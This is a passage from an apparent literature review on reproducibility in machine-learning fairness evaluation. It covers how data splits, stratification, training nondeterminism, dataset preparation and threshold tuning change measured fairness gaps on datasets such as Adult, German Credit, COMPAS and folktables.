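In many cases, the tuned classifiers were more accurate and their fairness results varied less between splits. For disparate impact, this was true of both preprocessing methods with both kinds of classifier. For the gap in false positive rates, it was true of the feature-adjusting method with both kinds of classifier, but of the other method, reweighing, only with decision trees. Schelter and colleagues list no such examples for the postprocessing methods. They show the results in scatter plots and don't give figures for how much the spread fell.

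Tuning plausibly helps because a decision tree with default settings can keep growing until it fits individual training examples, so changing a few examples can change many of its decisions. Limiting its depth and the size of its branches makes it more stable. Schelter and colleagues trained logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent, a step-by-step procedure that can produce quite different models if the step size is wrong.

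It is less clear how far missing tuning explains the variability in earlier studies. *FairPrep* describes this variability as "often an artifact" of missing tuning in its abstract, but says only that it "might be an artifact" in its results section. The second wording fits the evidence better, because Schelter and colleagues lacked the original random seeds and could not reproduce the earlier results directly. They saw a similar level of variation with default settings, which makes their explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

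The two studies also differ in their data and methods. Friedler and colleagues measured stability on Adult, which is about 30 times larger than German Credit even after they removed incomplete records. Three of their four fairness methods, including the covariance method whose variation had worried them, replace the usual training procedure, so they have no separate baseline that could have been left untuned.

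Tuning also cannot remove the noise in the test set. The smaller sex group makes up about 31% of German Credit, so a test set of 200 people has about 62 of its members, perhaps 19 of them with bad loans. If the classifier wrongly approves half of the bad loans in both groups, the gap in false positive rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Both teams also split the data at random without stratifying, so neither study shows how much of the variation came from uneven splits. Schelter and colleagues listed stratified sampling as future work.

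Results from a later benchmark, *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark; Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), suggest that dataset size matters a great deal. Han, Chi and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers ten times on each dataset, changing the split and the seed each time. They scaled the numeric features, so unscaled features did not affect the results.

| Dataset | Records | Average equalized odds gap between the sexes | Standard deviation over ten trials |
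|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 14.5 points | 11.6 points |
| Adult | 45,222 | 14.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Folktables income task | 195,665 | 3.4 points | 0.6 points |

On German Credit, the measured gap could easily be almost zero in one trial and 25 points in another. Untuned baselines probably explain some, but not all, of the variation that Friedler and colleagues saw in ordinary classifiers and the preprocessing method.

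### Different accuracies for the same datasets

Han and colleagues also compared the accuracy that five papers from 2013 to 2018 reported on two standard datasets. The highest and lowest figures differed by 0.17 on Adult and 0.09 on German Credit. Han and colleagues attribute these differences to inconsistent data preparation and splits, and use the comparison to argue for a standard benchmark.

These figures don't belong side by side in one results table, but we can't tell from the comparison why they differ. The five papers proposed different methods, and fairness methods are often designed to give up some accuracy. One of the Adult figures is about 0.68, below the 0.75 that a classifier would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

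The differences on the two datasets also need different explanations. A test set of 9,000 people from Adult gives accuracy a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a difference of 17 points is too large to come from the random split. It must come from the methods, the strength of the fairness constraint or the data preparation. For German Credit, a test set of 200 people gives a standard error of about 3 points. If three classifiers were equally good, their highest and lowest measured accuracies would still differ by about 5 points on average, so chance could explain a good part of the 9-point difference.

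### Different gaps from identical training runs

Even with the same split and the same random seed, two training runs can produce different models. Software for training neural networks does many calculations in parallel, and the order in which they finish can slightly change how results are rounded. These differences can grow over a long training run.

*Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (Qian, Pham and colleagues, 2021) measured how much fairness varies between repeated training runs. The researchers trained 22 fairness methods and five ordinary baselines for classifying images 16 times each, with the same data, split, settings, seed, initial weights and order of training examples. They scored the resulting 432 models on seven fairness metrics.

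The largest difference Qian and colleagues highlight was for a CelebA classifier trained with a fairness penalty. Its demographic parity gap was 27.3% in one run and 39.9% in another, a difference of 12.6 points. They call this "fairness variance", but it is the range across 16 runs, and the standard deviation was 2.9 points. This classifier was also an extreme case. For one baseline that assigns many labels to each photograph, the average gap moved by less than 0.1 points. For comparison, the same group had earlier found that identical runs could differ in accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

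Differences between identical training runs can reverse a conclusion. One method averaged 8.7% on a measure called bias amplification, worse than the baseline's 7.4%. But a researcher who trained each once could have got 6.1% for the method and 7.8% for the baseline, and reported an improvement. Such reversals were possible in 14 of 154 comparisons. In another case, one run fell below a 20% limit on disparate impact that has featured in a US legal case, and an identical run exceeded it.

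Qian and colleagues then searched seven leading conferences from 2016 to 2020 for papers on fairness in deep learning. Of the 32 papers they found, 11 (34.4%) used repeated identical runs in their evaluation, and only four came with working code that they could use to reproduce the results. These figures cover only deep learning. Many classifiers for tabular data, including naive Bayes, give the same model if the data and seed are the same, so repeated training matters less for them than repeated splitting.

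### What papers disclose about their data

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) is a broader survey that covers tabular datasets, which most fairness benchmarks use. It includes 142 papers, nearly all from an earlier survey of work up to 2021. Counting each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment gave 280 experiments, 262 of them involving prediction.

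Code was available for 108 of the 280 experiments (39%), which limits what a code audit like the one in *FairPrep* could cover. The papers often left gaps too. For 41 of the 262 prediction experiments, Simson and colleagues could not work out what the classifier was predicting, and for 23 they could not identify the protected attribute. For half of the prediction experiments, they had to guess which features the researchers had used or could not tell at all.

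Papers that did give details often used the same dataset in different ways. Of 69 papers using COMPAS, 59 explained how they treated race, and they used eight different approaches. Only one kept all six racial categories. Another 38 deleted people from some groups and 20 merged groups, and most ended up with two groups. Of 22 papers using German Credit, ten reported extracting sex from the data, which is impossible for the reason given earlier. The benchmark by Friedler and colleagues and the experiment in *FairPrep* have the same problem, so the groups they compare are not really men and women, although their figures still show how much results vary.

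To find out whether such choices matter, Simson and colleagues turned to Bank, a dataset of marketing calls in which the task is to predict whether a client will open a deposit account. Nine papers had used it in seven different ways. They differed in the version of the file, in the protected attribute (age, job or marital status) and in how they divided people into groups. The experiment went as follows:

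1. Prepare the data in each of the seven ways.
2. Train 13 standard models on each version and average their results over ten train-test splits.
3. Rank the models by F1, a performance score that balances missed positives against false alarms, and separately by equalized odds difference.
4. Compare the rankings between every two versions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

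The average correlation between versions was 0.75 for F1, so a model that did well on one version usually did well on the others. It was only 0.04 for equalized odds difference, so knowing which model was fairest under one paper's choices barely helped predict which would be fairest under another's. In one example, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another. Fairness rankings were also unstable when Simson and colleagues repeated the exercise with the fairness methods from Friedler and colleagues' benchmark.

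The experiment's design explains part of this contrast. F1 ignores groups, so changing the protected attribute affects it only slightly, through the features left for the model to use. Equalized odds difference measures something different when the attribute changes, because a model that treats younger and older clients alike may not treat married and single clients alike. The models also differed less on fairness than on F1 (an average spread of 0.10 compared with 0.20), so small changes could reorder them more easily. The experiment is strong evidence that two papers can both report fairness "on Bank" and measure different things. It is weaker evidence about minor cleaning choices, and it doesn't test the effect of the split.

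### Stated protocols in recent papers

Simson and colleagues checked some papers from 2023 and found much the same practices, except that folktables had been adopted rapidly. Three papers from 2026 show how much stated protocols can still differ. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) proposes a training method that makes a model rely on similar features for each group. *FairSplit* separates information about the protected attribute from the information a classifier uses. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) studies face detection, so its choices are only partly comparable with those for binary classification.

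| Paper | Split | Threshold | Tuning | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popoola and Sheppard | 60/20/20, stratified by label and group; results from five-fold cross-validation | Not stated | Grid search for every method; data not stated | Five folds |
| *FairSplit* | In one CelebA experiment, the official split, with 10% of the training images held out for validation | 0.5 | Settings must reach 95% of an ordinary model's validation performance; lowest demographic parity gap wins | Five seeds |
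| Moussi and colleagues | One test set for all experiments, with each image kept in one split; ratio not stated | Several limits on how closely a predicted box must match a face | No validation set stated | Three training runs |

The splits in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* and *False Confidence*, described earlier, are two more variants. These five papers aren't a survey, so they can't show how common any of these choices is today.

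Popoola and Sheppard's protocol sounds careful but leaves important questions open. They describe a split stratified by both label and group, which the earlier arithmetic supports. But their results come from five-fold cross-validation, in which every record serves as test data once, and they don't explain how the split relates to the cross-validation. If the grid search used records that later appeared in a test fold, the settings it chose were not independent of the test data. They also list 4,522 records for Adult, while the usual cleaned file has 45,222, which may be a typing error.

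Popoola and Sheppard's COMPAS results are harder to reconcile with other work. Their ordinary classifier has an F1 score of 0.967, compared with about 0.60 in the benchmark by Han and colleagues. With 6,172 people in the dataset, a different split could not produce such a difference. The features or the target may differ. Popoola and Sheppard give the target as "likelihood of recidivism", which could mean actual re-arrest or the risk score that the COMPAS software assigns. Five of their seven methods also have exactly the same F1 score and equalized odds gap, so this version of the dataset can't be used to distinguish between those five.

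*FairSplit* gives a more specific protocol for thresholds and selection, but the rule printed with its main results mentions validation data only for the performance requirement. It doesn't specify which data are used to find the lowest demographic parity gap, the step where tuning on the test set would bias the results most.

Its results on Adult also show why a paper should state its threshold. At 0.5, the new method had an average demographic parity gap of 1.0 point, compared with 1.9 for a rival that penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and group. The order reversed when the researchers measured the gap at whichever threshold made it largest, which gave 19.8 points for the new method and 11.2 for the rival. The new method's scores were bunched in a narrow range below 0.5, where a small change in the threshold can alter many decisions.

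## Experiments that vary how the data are split

Friedler et al. and Schelter et al. redrew their splits many times, but always purely at random, so their results cannot show whether stratification matters. Testing this requires changing the type of split and keeping everything else the same. The largest experiment of this kind is *One Model Many Scores*, in which stratification affected the measured gap more than the choice of model, features or threshold did. This is surprising, because the arithmetic for groups of ordinary size predicts only a small effect. The results suggest that a few people in the data account for most of the effect.

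### Nine choices and 61,440 models

Simson and colleagues borrowed a method from psychology called multiverse analysis. Analysts list the choices they could reasonably make with a dataset, run the analysis under every combination, and look at the whole spread of results.

They applied it to the public health insurance task from folktables, which covers people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. The imagined user is an agency that wants to help people who probably lack public coverage, so a positive decision means "predicted to be covered". The protected attribute is race, and the fairness metric is the equalized odds difference.

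| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Features left out | None, race, sex, or both |
| Racial groups dropped from the training data | None, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" |
| Scaling of numeric features | No or yes |
| Age | Exact, ten-year bins, or three or four equally filled bins |
| Income | Exact, $10,000 bins, or three or four equally filled bins |
| Encoding of categories | A separate column for each, or a single number |
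| Model | Logistic regression, elastic net, random forest or gradient boosting |
| Stratification of the train-test split | None, by label, by race, or by both |
| Cutoff for a positive decision | A score of 0.5, all but the lowest 10% of scores, or all but the lowest 25% |

The options give 61,440 combinations, and the researchers trained a model with default settings for each. An earlier version of the study, *Everything, Everywhere All in One Evaluation* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023), had a tenth choice, whether to merge the smaller racial groups when measuring fairness. The final version treats that as a separate question about evaluation.

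The gaps covered the entire range from 0 to 1. Most models had similar F1 scores but very different gaps, and the correlation between the two was only 0.15. A small gap did not always indicate a good model. Some models had an F1 score of zero, meaning they correctly identified nobody with coverage, and a model that gives nobody a positive decision has a gap of exactly zero.

### Dividing up the variance

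Simson and colleagues used functional analysis of variance (fANOVA) to find out which choices produced this variation. It divides the variance of the results into shares due to the main effects of individual choices and shares due to interactions between choices. A choice has a main effect if the results differ between its options after averaging over everything else. Two choices interact if the effect of one depends on which option the analyst picks for the other.

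Stratification alone explained 37.5% of the variance in the equalized odds difference, the cutoff alone explained 8.1%, and the interaction between the two explained 31.3%. No other effect explained more than 0.8%. The model type, the features and all the other preparation choices, with their interactions, together explained less than a quarter of the variance.

The researchers write that stratifying by label leads to "noticeably lower fairness scores". The average gaps in their figure show that they mean less fair results, even though a lower value of the metric means a fairer result.

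| Cutoff | Average gap, stratified by label | Average gap, the other three options |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.69 |
| Lowest 10% predicted uncovered | 0.99 | 0.21 to 0.25 |
| Lowest 25% predicted uncovered | 0.96 | 0.41 to 0.58 |

Stratifying by label gave by far the largest gaps at the two ranking-based cutoffs. At the default cutoff of 0.5, it gave a smaller gap than two of the other options, including stratifying by both label and race, where the gap averaged about 0.7. The interaction between stratification and cutoff is so large because no option gave the smallest or largest gap at every cutoff.

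The three main shares follow almost directly from these averages. There are twelve averages, one for each combination of stratification and cutoff, and each covers 5,120 models.

1. The variance of the twelve averages is 0.064.
2. Averaged over the three cutoffs, the gap is 0.84 for stratification by label and between 0.39 and 0.46 for the other options. The variance of these four numbers is 0.031, the main effect of stratification.
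3. Averaged over the four types of split, the gap is 0.57, 0.42 and 0.61 at the three cutoffs. The variance of these numbers is 0.007, the main effect of the cutoff.
4. The remaining 0.026 is the interaction.

The three parts are in nearly the same proportion as 37.5, 31.3 and 8.1. This is reassuring because fANOVA can mislead: it fits a random forest to the results and then divides up the variance of the forest's predictions, which may differ from the results. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, built an artificial example with three choices. Changing either of the first two always moved accuracy by 5 points, up or down depending on the other, while changing the third moved it by 4. fANOVA wrongly ranked the third as the most important. The calculation from the twelve averages doesn't use a forest, so this problem cannot explain the large shares for stratification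 and cutoff.

Rewolinski and colleagues also distinguish a choice's main effect from its total effect, which includes all its interactions. For stratification, the main effect and the three largest interactions add up to about 70% of the variance. So the type of split was clearly associated with very different gaps in this experiment, but it is harder to say whether stratification itself caused them.

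### A few people in four test sets

The dataset has nine racial categories. The main analysis kept them all separate and measured the largest difference in true or false positive rate between any two. The smallest category holds about 0.01% of the data, and the smallest two together hold 0.33%. If a dataset had 100,000 people, the smallest category would contain ten, and a 20% test set would include about two of them. A true or false positive rate for that category could then be based on one person, in which case it could only be 0 or 1.

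An average gap of 0.99 is hard to explain in any other way. At that cutoff, about 90% of people receive a positive decision. A gap of 0.99 requires one group to have a true or false positive rate close to 0 while another has a rate close to 1. A group with hundreds of people in the relevant cell could have a rate near 0 only if almost all of them had scores in the lowest tenth. This would also have to happen in nearly all of the 5,120 models, including both logistic regressions and random forests, with and without race as a feature. If the cell has only one person, the rate is 0 whenever that person scores below the cutoff.

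The comparison with an unstratified split supports the same conclusion. At the 10% cutoff, the average gap was 0.99 when the split was stratified by label alone and at most 0.25 when it was not stratified. Stratifying by label is very unlikely to have a systematic effect that large, since the earlier comparison of splits showed that it does almost nothing to control the size of the smallest cells. A different draw of two or three people could produce a difference of this size.

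Training many models does not average out this luck, because many of them share a test set. With one random seed, each type of split produces one division of the data, which 15,360 models use. The main analysis therefore has 61,440 models but only four test sets. If one of those sets contains an unusual person in a tiny cell, that person affects a quarter of the results, and the resulting difference looks like an effect of stratification.

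Because random splits can affect fairness, Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five more seeds. They report "highly similar results" for the overall variation and for the relative importance of the choices. Their appendix contains histograms of the gap for each repeat and correlations between the importance estimates, but it does not show which type of split had the larger gap in each repeat. The repeats therefore support the finding that stratification matters, but no published result confirms that stratifying by label makes gaps larger.

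Stratification can easily seem important in repeated runs even when the direction of its apparent effect varies. Suppose the type of split has no effect, and each test set has a 50% chance of containing a person who produces a very large gap. In a run with four test sets, there is an 87.5% chance that some contain such a person and others do not, which would make stratification seem to matter. This would happen in all six runs about 45% of the time. The repeated results are also compatible with a real effect, so they do not settle whether stratification matters.

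The results for stratification by both label and race need the same caution. With this split, the rate in a cell with one or two members still depends on which people are chosen, so the average gap of about 0.7 at the default cutoff is not evidence that the split is worse than the others.

The experiment provides strong evidence that the measured gap can depend on the split when the metric takes the largest difference over very small groups, but little evidence about which type of split gives the fairest or most accurate measurement. Simson and colleagues have published their full results, so other researchers can check the direction of the effect and find which groups produced the extreme values.

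### One model, 28 evaluations

In a second study, Simson and colleagues left the trained models alone and changed only how they measured fairness. They varied three choices:

- whether to compare all racial groups separately or to compare white people with everyone else;
- whether to exclude from the evaluation any groups that had been dropped from the training data;
- whether to use the full test set or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles, people in San Francisco or US citizens only.

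Together these give 28 evaluations per model and 1,720,320 results. For 94.5% of the models, the largest and smallest gaps differed by at least 0.9. For 5.8%, they differed by 1.0, so the same model scored as perfectly fair in one evaluation and as unfair as possible in another.

One example with a typical amount of variation is a random forest with the default cutoff, trained without race as a feature and without the two smallest racial groups. On the full test set, with all groups separate, its equalized odds difference is 0.638. Leaving the two smallest groups out of the evaluation too removes only 0.33% of the people but lowers the difference by nearly half, to about 0.33. Comparing white people with everyone else reduces it to 0.02. The researchers describe this as reaching a perfect score of 0, although the smallest value in their figure for this model is 0.02.

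A second model, chosen for its high variation, had a gap of 1.00 in 12 of the 14 evaluations with separate groups. In the other two, which used the same subset of people, the gap was about 0.1. When the smaller groups were merged, it was never above 0.17. When adding a few people to the test set raises the gap from 0.1 to 1.00, the gap probably depends on a cell with very few people.

Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing a favourable evaluation to make an unchanged model look fairer. Unlike test-set tuning, it need not change any of the model's decisions. But both have the same statistical cause, which is trying several options on the same test data and reporting the best.

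A paper could also use any of the 28 evaluations for innocent reasons. In their survey of data practices, Simson and colleagues found that researchers often exclude small groups for convenience, for example to reduce many groups to two, and sometimes for privacy. COMPAS covers a single county because collecting such data for a larger area would have been difficult. A reader who sees only the final number cannot tell whether the researchers had a good reason for their evaluation or tried several and kept the one with the best result.

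Merging groups makes the measurement less noisy but can hide real differences. Suppose white people have a true positive rate of 0.7, and everyone else belongs to one of two equally large groups, with rates of 0.5 and 0.9. The merged rate is also 0.7, so the reported gap is zero, while the largest gap between the separate groups is 0.4. Neither the merged gap of 0.02 nor the gap of 0.638 is enough to tell whether the random forest treats all racial groups alike.

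#### Reporting every combination

As a remedy, Simson and colleagues propose publishing the results of all plausible evaluations instead of one. For a finished model, this takes little computation because the model doesn't need retraining. They suggest that people affected by a system, or others with a stake in it, could demand such an analysis. They also warn developers not to use it to search for the evaluation with the best score.

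Varying the design as well takes more computation, but a sample of the combinations can be enough. Importance estimates from a random 1% of the models (about 600) had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. That figure mostly reflects the few large effects. The correlation between the rankings of all the effects was only 0.53, so a small sample can identify the important choices but not reliably rank the minor ones. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes multiversum, a Python package that grew out of this study and lets other researchers run such analyses.

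Publishing all the results makes it much harder to hide an unfavourable one, but readers still won't know which result to believe. The range alone is almost useless for comparing models. If 94.5% of models have a range of at least 0.9, a new model with a range of 0.95 is unremarkable. The individual results are more useful, because readers can compare two models under the same evaluation. Readers would also need the number of people in each cell to see which large gaps come from only one or two cases.

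The outcome still depends on which options the analysts include. As Rewolinski and colleagues point out for importance scores, leaving out a choice or an option changes the ranking of the others. If the insurance study had merged the small racial groups from the start, stratification might well have ranked as a minor choice.

### Other experiments

Few other studies compare types of split. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) compares ordinary five-fold cross-validation with a version stratified by label. The researchers used 30 random seeds for each configuration, which separates the effect of the split type from random variation much better than one seed or six. They measured fairness by the difference and ratio of selection rates and by a prejudice index.

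However, neither version in that design balances the protected groups, so the comparison cannot show what happens when researchers stratify by both label and group. Averaging over the five folds of cross-validation also cancels part of the imbalance, because if one fold has too many of a group's positives, the others have too few. A single train-test split, which most benchmarks report, does not average out the imbalance in this way.

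Other experiments hold the data fixed and vary the training. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports that a neural network's average odds gap, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rate, varies widely between runs. The order in which the network sees the training examples has an immediate effect on fairness. The researchers could control performance on particular groups by deliberately arranging this order, with little change in overall accuracy.

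A new data split usually changes the order of the training examples too. When both change, the variation in results includes training noise that has nothing to do with who is in the test set. For neural networks, that noise could be large enough to hide or mimic an effect of stratification.

Later multiverse studies have had other aims. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, combine the multiverse approach with conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. They argue that uncertainty should be part of how people design and evaluate fair models. This supports reporting more than a single number, but that is a separate question from how to divide a dataset.

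Most of the direct evidence on stratifying by both label and group comes from one dataset, with one prediction task and race as the only protected attribute. Simson and colleagues say that they explored a single use case and make no general claim about which choices matter most.

A better experiment would not be difficult to run on a dataset as large as folktables:

1. Set aside a large pool of people and train one model on the rest.
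2. Draw many test sets from the pool with each of the four types of split, and compare both the average gap and how much it varies. The model never changes, so any difference comes from the test sets.
3. Repeat the comparison with a newly trained model for every split, using the same training seeds for all four types. Any further difference comes from the effect of the split on training.

The number of splits matters more than the number of models. If a tiny cell makes the gap either 0.2 or 1.0 with equal probability, the gap's standard deviation is 0.4. The difference between two options' average gaps then has a standard error of 0.23 with six test sets per option, as in the insurance study and its repeats, and under 0.06 with 100. An error under 0.06 is small enough to show whether stratifying by label raises the average gap by anything close to 0.7.

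For cells of ordinary size, the effect would be much harder to detect. In the earlier example with about 20 positives in the smaller group, stratification lowered the standard error of that group's true positive rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. An experiment would need roughly 10,000 splits per option to detect a difference that small, and the difference would change few benchmark results.

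## Experiments that vary which data thresholds and models are tuned on

After splitting the data, researchers have to decide which part to use to impose a fairness constraint, set a threshold or choose a model. In experiments that vary this decision, classifiers usually look fairer on the data used to tune them than on new people. The gap depends mainly on how closely the model fits the tuning data and how many people are in the smallest cells.

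### Constraints on data the model has memorized

Many inprocessing methods check their fairness constraint on the training data. If a model classifies every training example correctly, its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. The equal opportunity and equalized odds differences are then both zero, so the method has nothing to correct. The model still makes mistakes on new people, and it may make more in one group than in another.

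Demographic parity differs because a classifier that makes no mistakes can still select groups at different rates, as in the lending example. The method therefore has a gap to correct even when the model fits its training data perfectly. But a model that has memorized its training data gives the people in that data more extreme scores than it gives new people, so an adjustment that equalizes selection rates in training may not equalize them on new data.

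*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) compares inprocessing methods for neural networks trained on different amounts of COMPAS data, with sex as the protected attribute. For every method, fairness was worse on test data than on training data, and the difference was largest when training data were scarce.

Evidence from larger networks is harder to interpret. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, with and without penalties for treating the sexes differently. They measured how well each network ranked images with a condition above images without it, on the scale Lotfinia and colleagues used.

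| Training method | Average gap between the sexes, training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized odds penalty on training data | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equalized odds penalty on validation data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the networks overfit the fairness penalties, even when the penalty uses separate data. However, the test set has only 234 images, while the validation set has about 45,000. The gap for the network trained without a penalty rose from 0.007 on the validation set to 0.047 on the test set. That network had no penalty to overfit, so the rise is probably due to the small number of test images or to their being labelled by radiologists. The validation results are more informative, and they show that the penalties changed almost nothing, although there was little unfairness to remove.

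A constraint that covers too few people can also fail on test data, even when the model makes many training errors. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), constrained training reduced violations on the test data in six of seven experiments. The exception was Adult, where the constraint for Black people relied on 345 positives in the training data, 42 in validation and 179 in test. One constrained classifier had much smaller violations than the unconstrained one on the training and validation data, but not on the test data. A rate of 0.6 measured on 42 people has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, so a good validation result was weak evidence that the constraint would hold on the test data.

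### Enforcing the constraint on separate data

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, treat the strength of a fairness penalty like any other setting and choose it on validation data. Their procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Fit the model on the training data, with a penalty for breaking the constraint.
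2. Check the constraint on the validation data. Raise the penalty if the model breaks it, lower the penalty if not, and return to step 1.

This produces a series of models, and the final classifier picks among them at random. Cotter and colleagues prove that its violation on new people is at most of the order of

ε + G,

where ε measures how far the procedure still is from settling down, and G is the largest difference between an average over the sample and the same average over the population. If the training data serve both steps, G has to cover every model the learner could have produced, which is an enormous set for a neural network. With separate validation data, G covers only the models in the series. The guarantee requires the training loss to generalize reasonably well too. In practice, the penalty must also be able to change the model, and it may have little effect on one that makes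 no training errors.

Adjusting the thresholds of a finished model avoids this difficulty. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, describe an open-source toolkit that gives each group its own threshold and searches for the best combination:

1. Train a classifier, then use it to score the people in the validation set.
2. Within each group, sort people from the highest score to the lowest.
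3. Go down the list and keep running totals of positives and negatives. For a threshold just below any person, these totals are the true positives and false positives. Subtract them from the group's totals to get the false negatives and true negatives.
4. Combine every candidate threshold for one group with every candidate for the others. Use the stored counts to compute the performance and fairness gap of each combination.
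5. Among the combinations that meet the fairness limit, keep the one with the best performance. If none meets it, keep the closest.

In the lending example, thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B are one such combination. They equalize the true positive rates and give an accuracy of 84%.

With the running totals, the software doesn't have to go through everyone again for each combination, but the number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of groups. 100 candidates per group give 10,000 combinations for two groups and ten billion for five. On Adult, the search took 0.04 seconds for two groups and 43 seconds for five.

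Delaney and colleagues compared this approach with Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method, which enforces the constraint on training data. They used three kinds of model with default settings, and all three fitted the training data perfectly. The table gives the equal opportunity difference.

| Model and dataset | Fairlearn, training | Fairlearn, test | OxonFair, validation | OxonFair, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
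| Decision tree, Adult | 0% | 8.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Random forest, Adult | 0% | 7.5% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| XGBoost, heart attack patients | 0% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

On Adult, both approaches had the same test accuracy with the tree (81%) and the forest (86%). With XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, test accuracy was 89% for Fairlearn and 87% for OxonFair. The heart attack data were originally balanced, so the researchers created unfairness by removing half of the men without complications.

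The large differences in this table are more reliable than the small ones. A 30% test set from Adult would have about 300 to 500 positives in the smaller group, which gives the gap a standard error of 2 to 3 points. Sampling error of that size could explain why the tree's gap fell between validation and test while the forest's rose, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of 7.5 and 8.8 points.

Default settings are also close to the worst case for a fairness constraint enforced on training data. When Delaney and colleagues required at least 20 training examples in each leaf of a random forest, its errors were similar on the training, validation and test data. Tuning the base model carefully, as Schelter and colleagues recommended for other reasons, would therefore remove part of OxonFair's advantage.

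### The same correction fitted on different data

The comparison with Fairlearn changes both the method and the data, but two other studies change only the data used to fit the method.

Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, simulated 5,000 people in six classes and two groups. They trained a random forest, then shifted its scores so that both groups would be assigned to each class equally often. In one version, they trained the forest on 60% of the data, fitted the shifts on another 20% and tested on the rest. In the other, they used the same 80% for both training and fitting the shifts.

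Over 30 repetitions, the version without separate data was less fair despite having more training data, and it could be even less fair than a forest with no correction. Denis and colleagues also prove that, with separate data on N people, the expected unfairness exceeds the chosen limit by at most a constant divided by √N, whatever model produced the scores. This data doesn't need labels because the criterion is demographic parity.

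Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which sets group thresholds with some randomization, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. The eight evaluations include COMPAS, folktables, consumer loans, farm loans, health care use, school performance and law school admissions, with two using the same law school data. Each combination of model and dataset is one case. Thresholds fitted for demographic parity reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5.

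Narla fitted these thresholds on the training data, then checked the failures. In the case of the random forests, the choice of data reversed the result:

| Random forest | Gap before correction | Thresholds fitted on training data | Thresholds fitted on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School performance | 23.5 points | 36.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Health care use | 8.9 points (8.6 in the held-out run) | 25.3 points | 3.7 points |

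The forests had training accuracies of 100% and 99.6%, so their training scores were a poor guide to their scores for other people. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, fitting thresholds on held-out data gave smaller improvements in all four cases. These models memorize less, and the held-out set was only a quarter of the training data. For a model that barely overfits, the harm from setting thresholds on so many fewer people may outweigh the benefit of using held-out data.

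The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The school data covers only 395 pupils, and if Narla tested on a fifth of them, as on COMPAS, the gap between boys and girls has a standard error of about 11 points.

The other four failures above 20 points came from COMPAS and folktables, where very small groups determined the measured gap. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For logistic regression, the thresholds seemed to widen the COMPAS gap from 54.5 to 71.4 points, but they narrowed it from 38.5 to 18.7 points when only groups with at least 30 people were compared. With that minimum, the thresholds reduced the gap for all six models on these two datasets, and the total number of cases with a reduction rose from 9 of 14 to 13.

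One of the three increases in nearly fair cases was negligible, from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two were on farm loans, where the gap for gradient boosting rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The original model predicted default for only about 2% of borrowers, so the groups could not differ by many points. ThresholdOptimizer was set to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, and it raised the predicted default rate to between 16% and 19%. Part of the increase in the gap therefore probably comes from the new objective. Narla did not run a model tuned for balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint, which would have separated the effect of the objective from that of the constraint.

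There is still good statistical reason to expect the general pattern, because thresholds fitted on a sample leave some error whatever the original gap. Correction helps on average when the original gap is much larger than that error, but can easily widen the gap when it is smaller. Narla's advice to measure the gap before correcting it makes sense, but four nearly fair cases from two lending datasets are too few to establish a cutoff at 5 points.

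Narla also had to fix the seed that ThresholdOptimizer uses to randomize some decisions. With only the classifiers' seeds fixed, the results changed between identical runs.

### How much fairness survives from validation to test

Validation data are better for tuning than training data the model has memorized, but tuning can overfit them too. In the OxonFair comparison, XGBoost's gap was 0.6% on the validation data and 2.9% on the test data. Fairness deteriorated more on text. For hate speech detection on Twitter, Delaney and colleagues limited the equal opportunity difference between men and women to 5% on the validation set. They tested six versions, combining each of three performance goals with either known or inferred gender. On the test set, the difference ranged from 2.1% to 13.0% and exceeded the limit in five of the six versions, though it was always below the uncorrected model's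 21.4%.

On a second text dataset, with religion as the protected attribute, all six versions stayed below 5%. Delaney and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to the small number of positive examples. Using people's true gender or religion instead of inferring it did not reliably improve the results.

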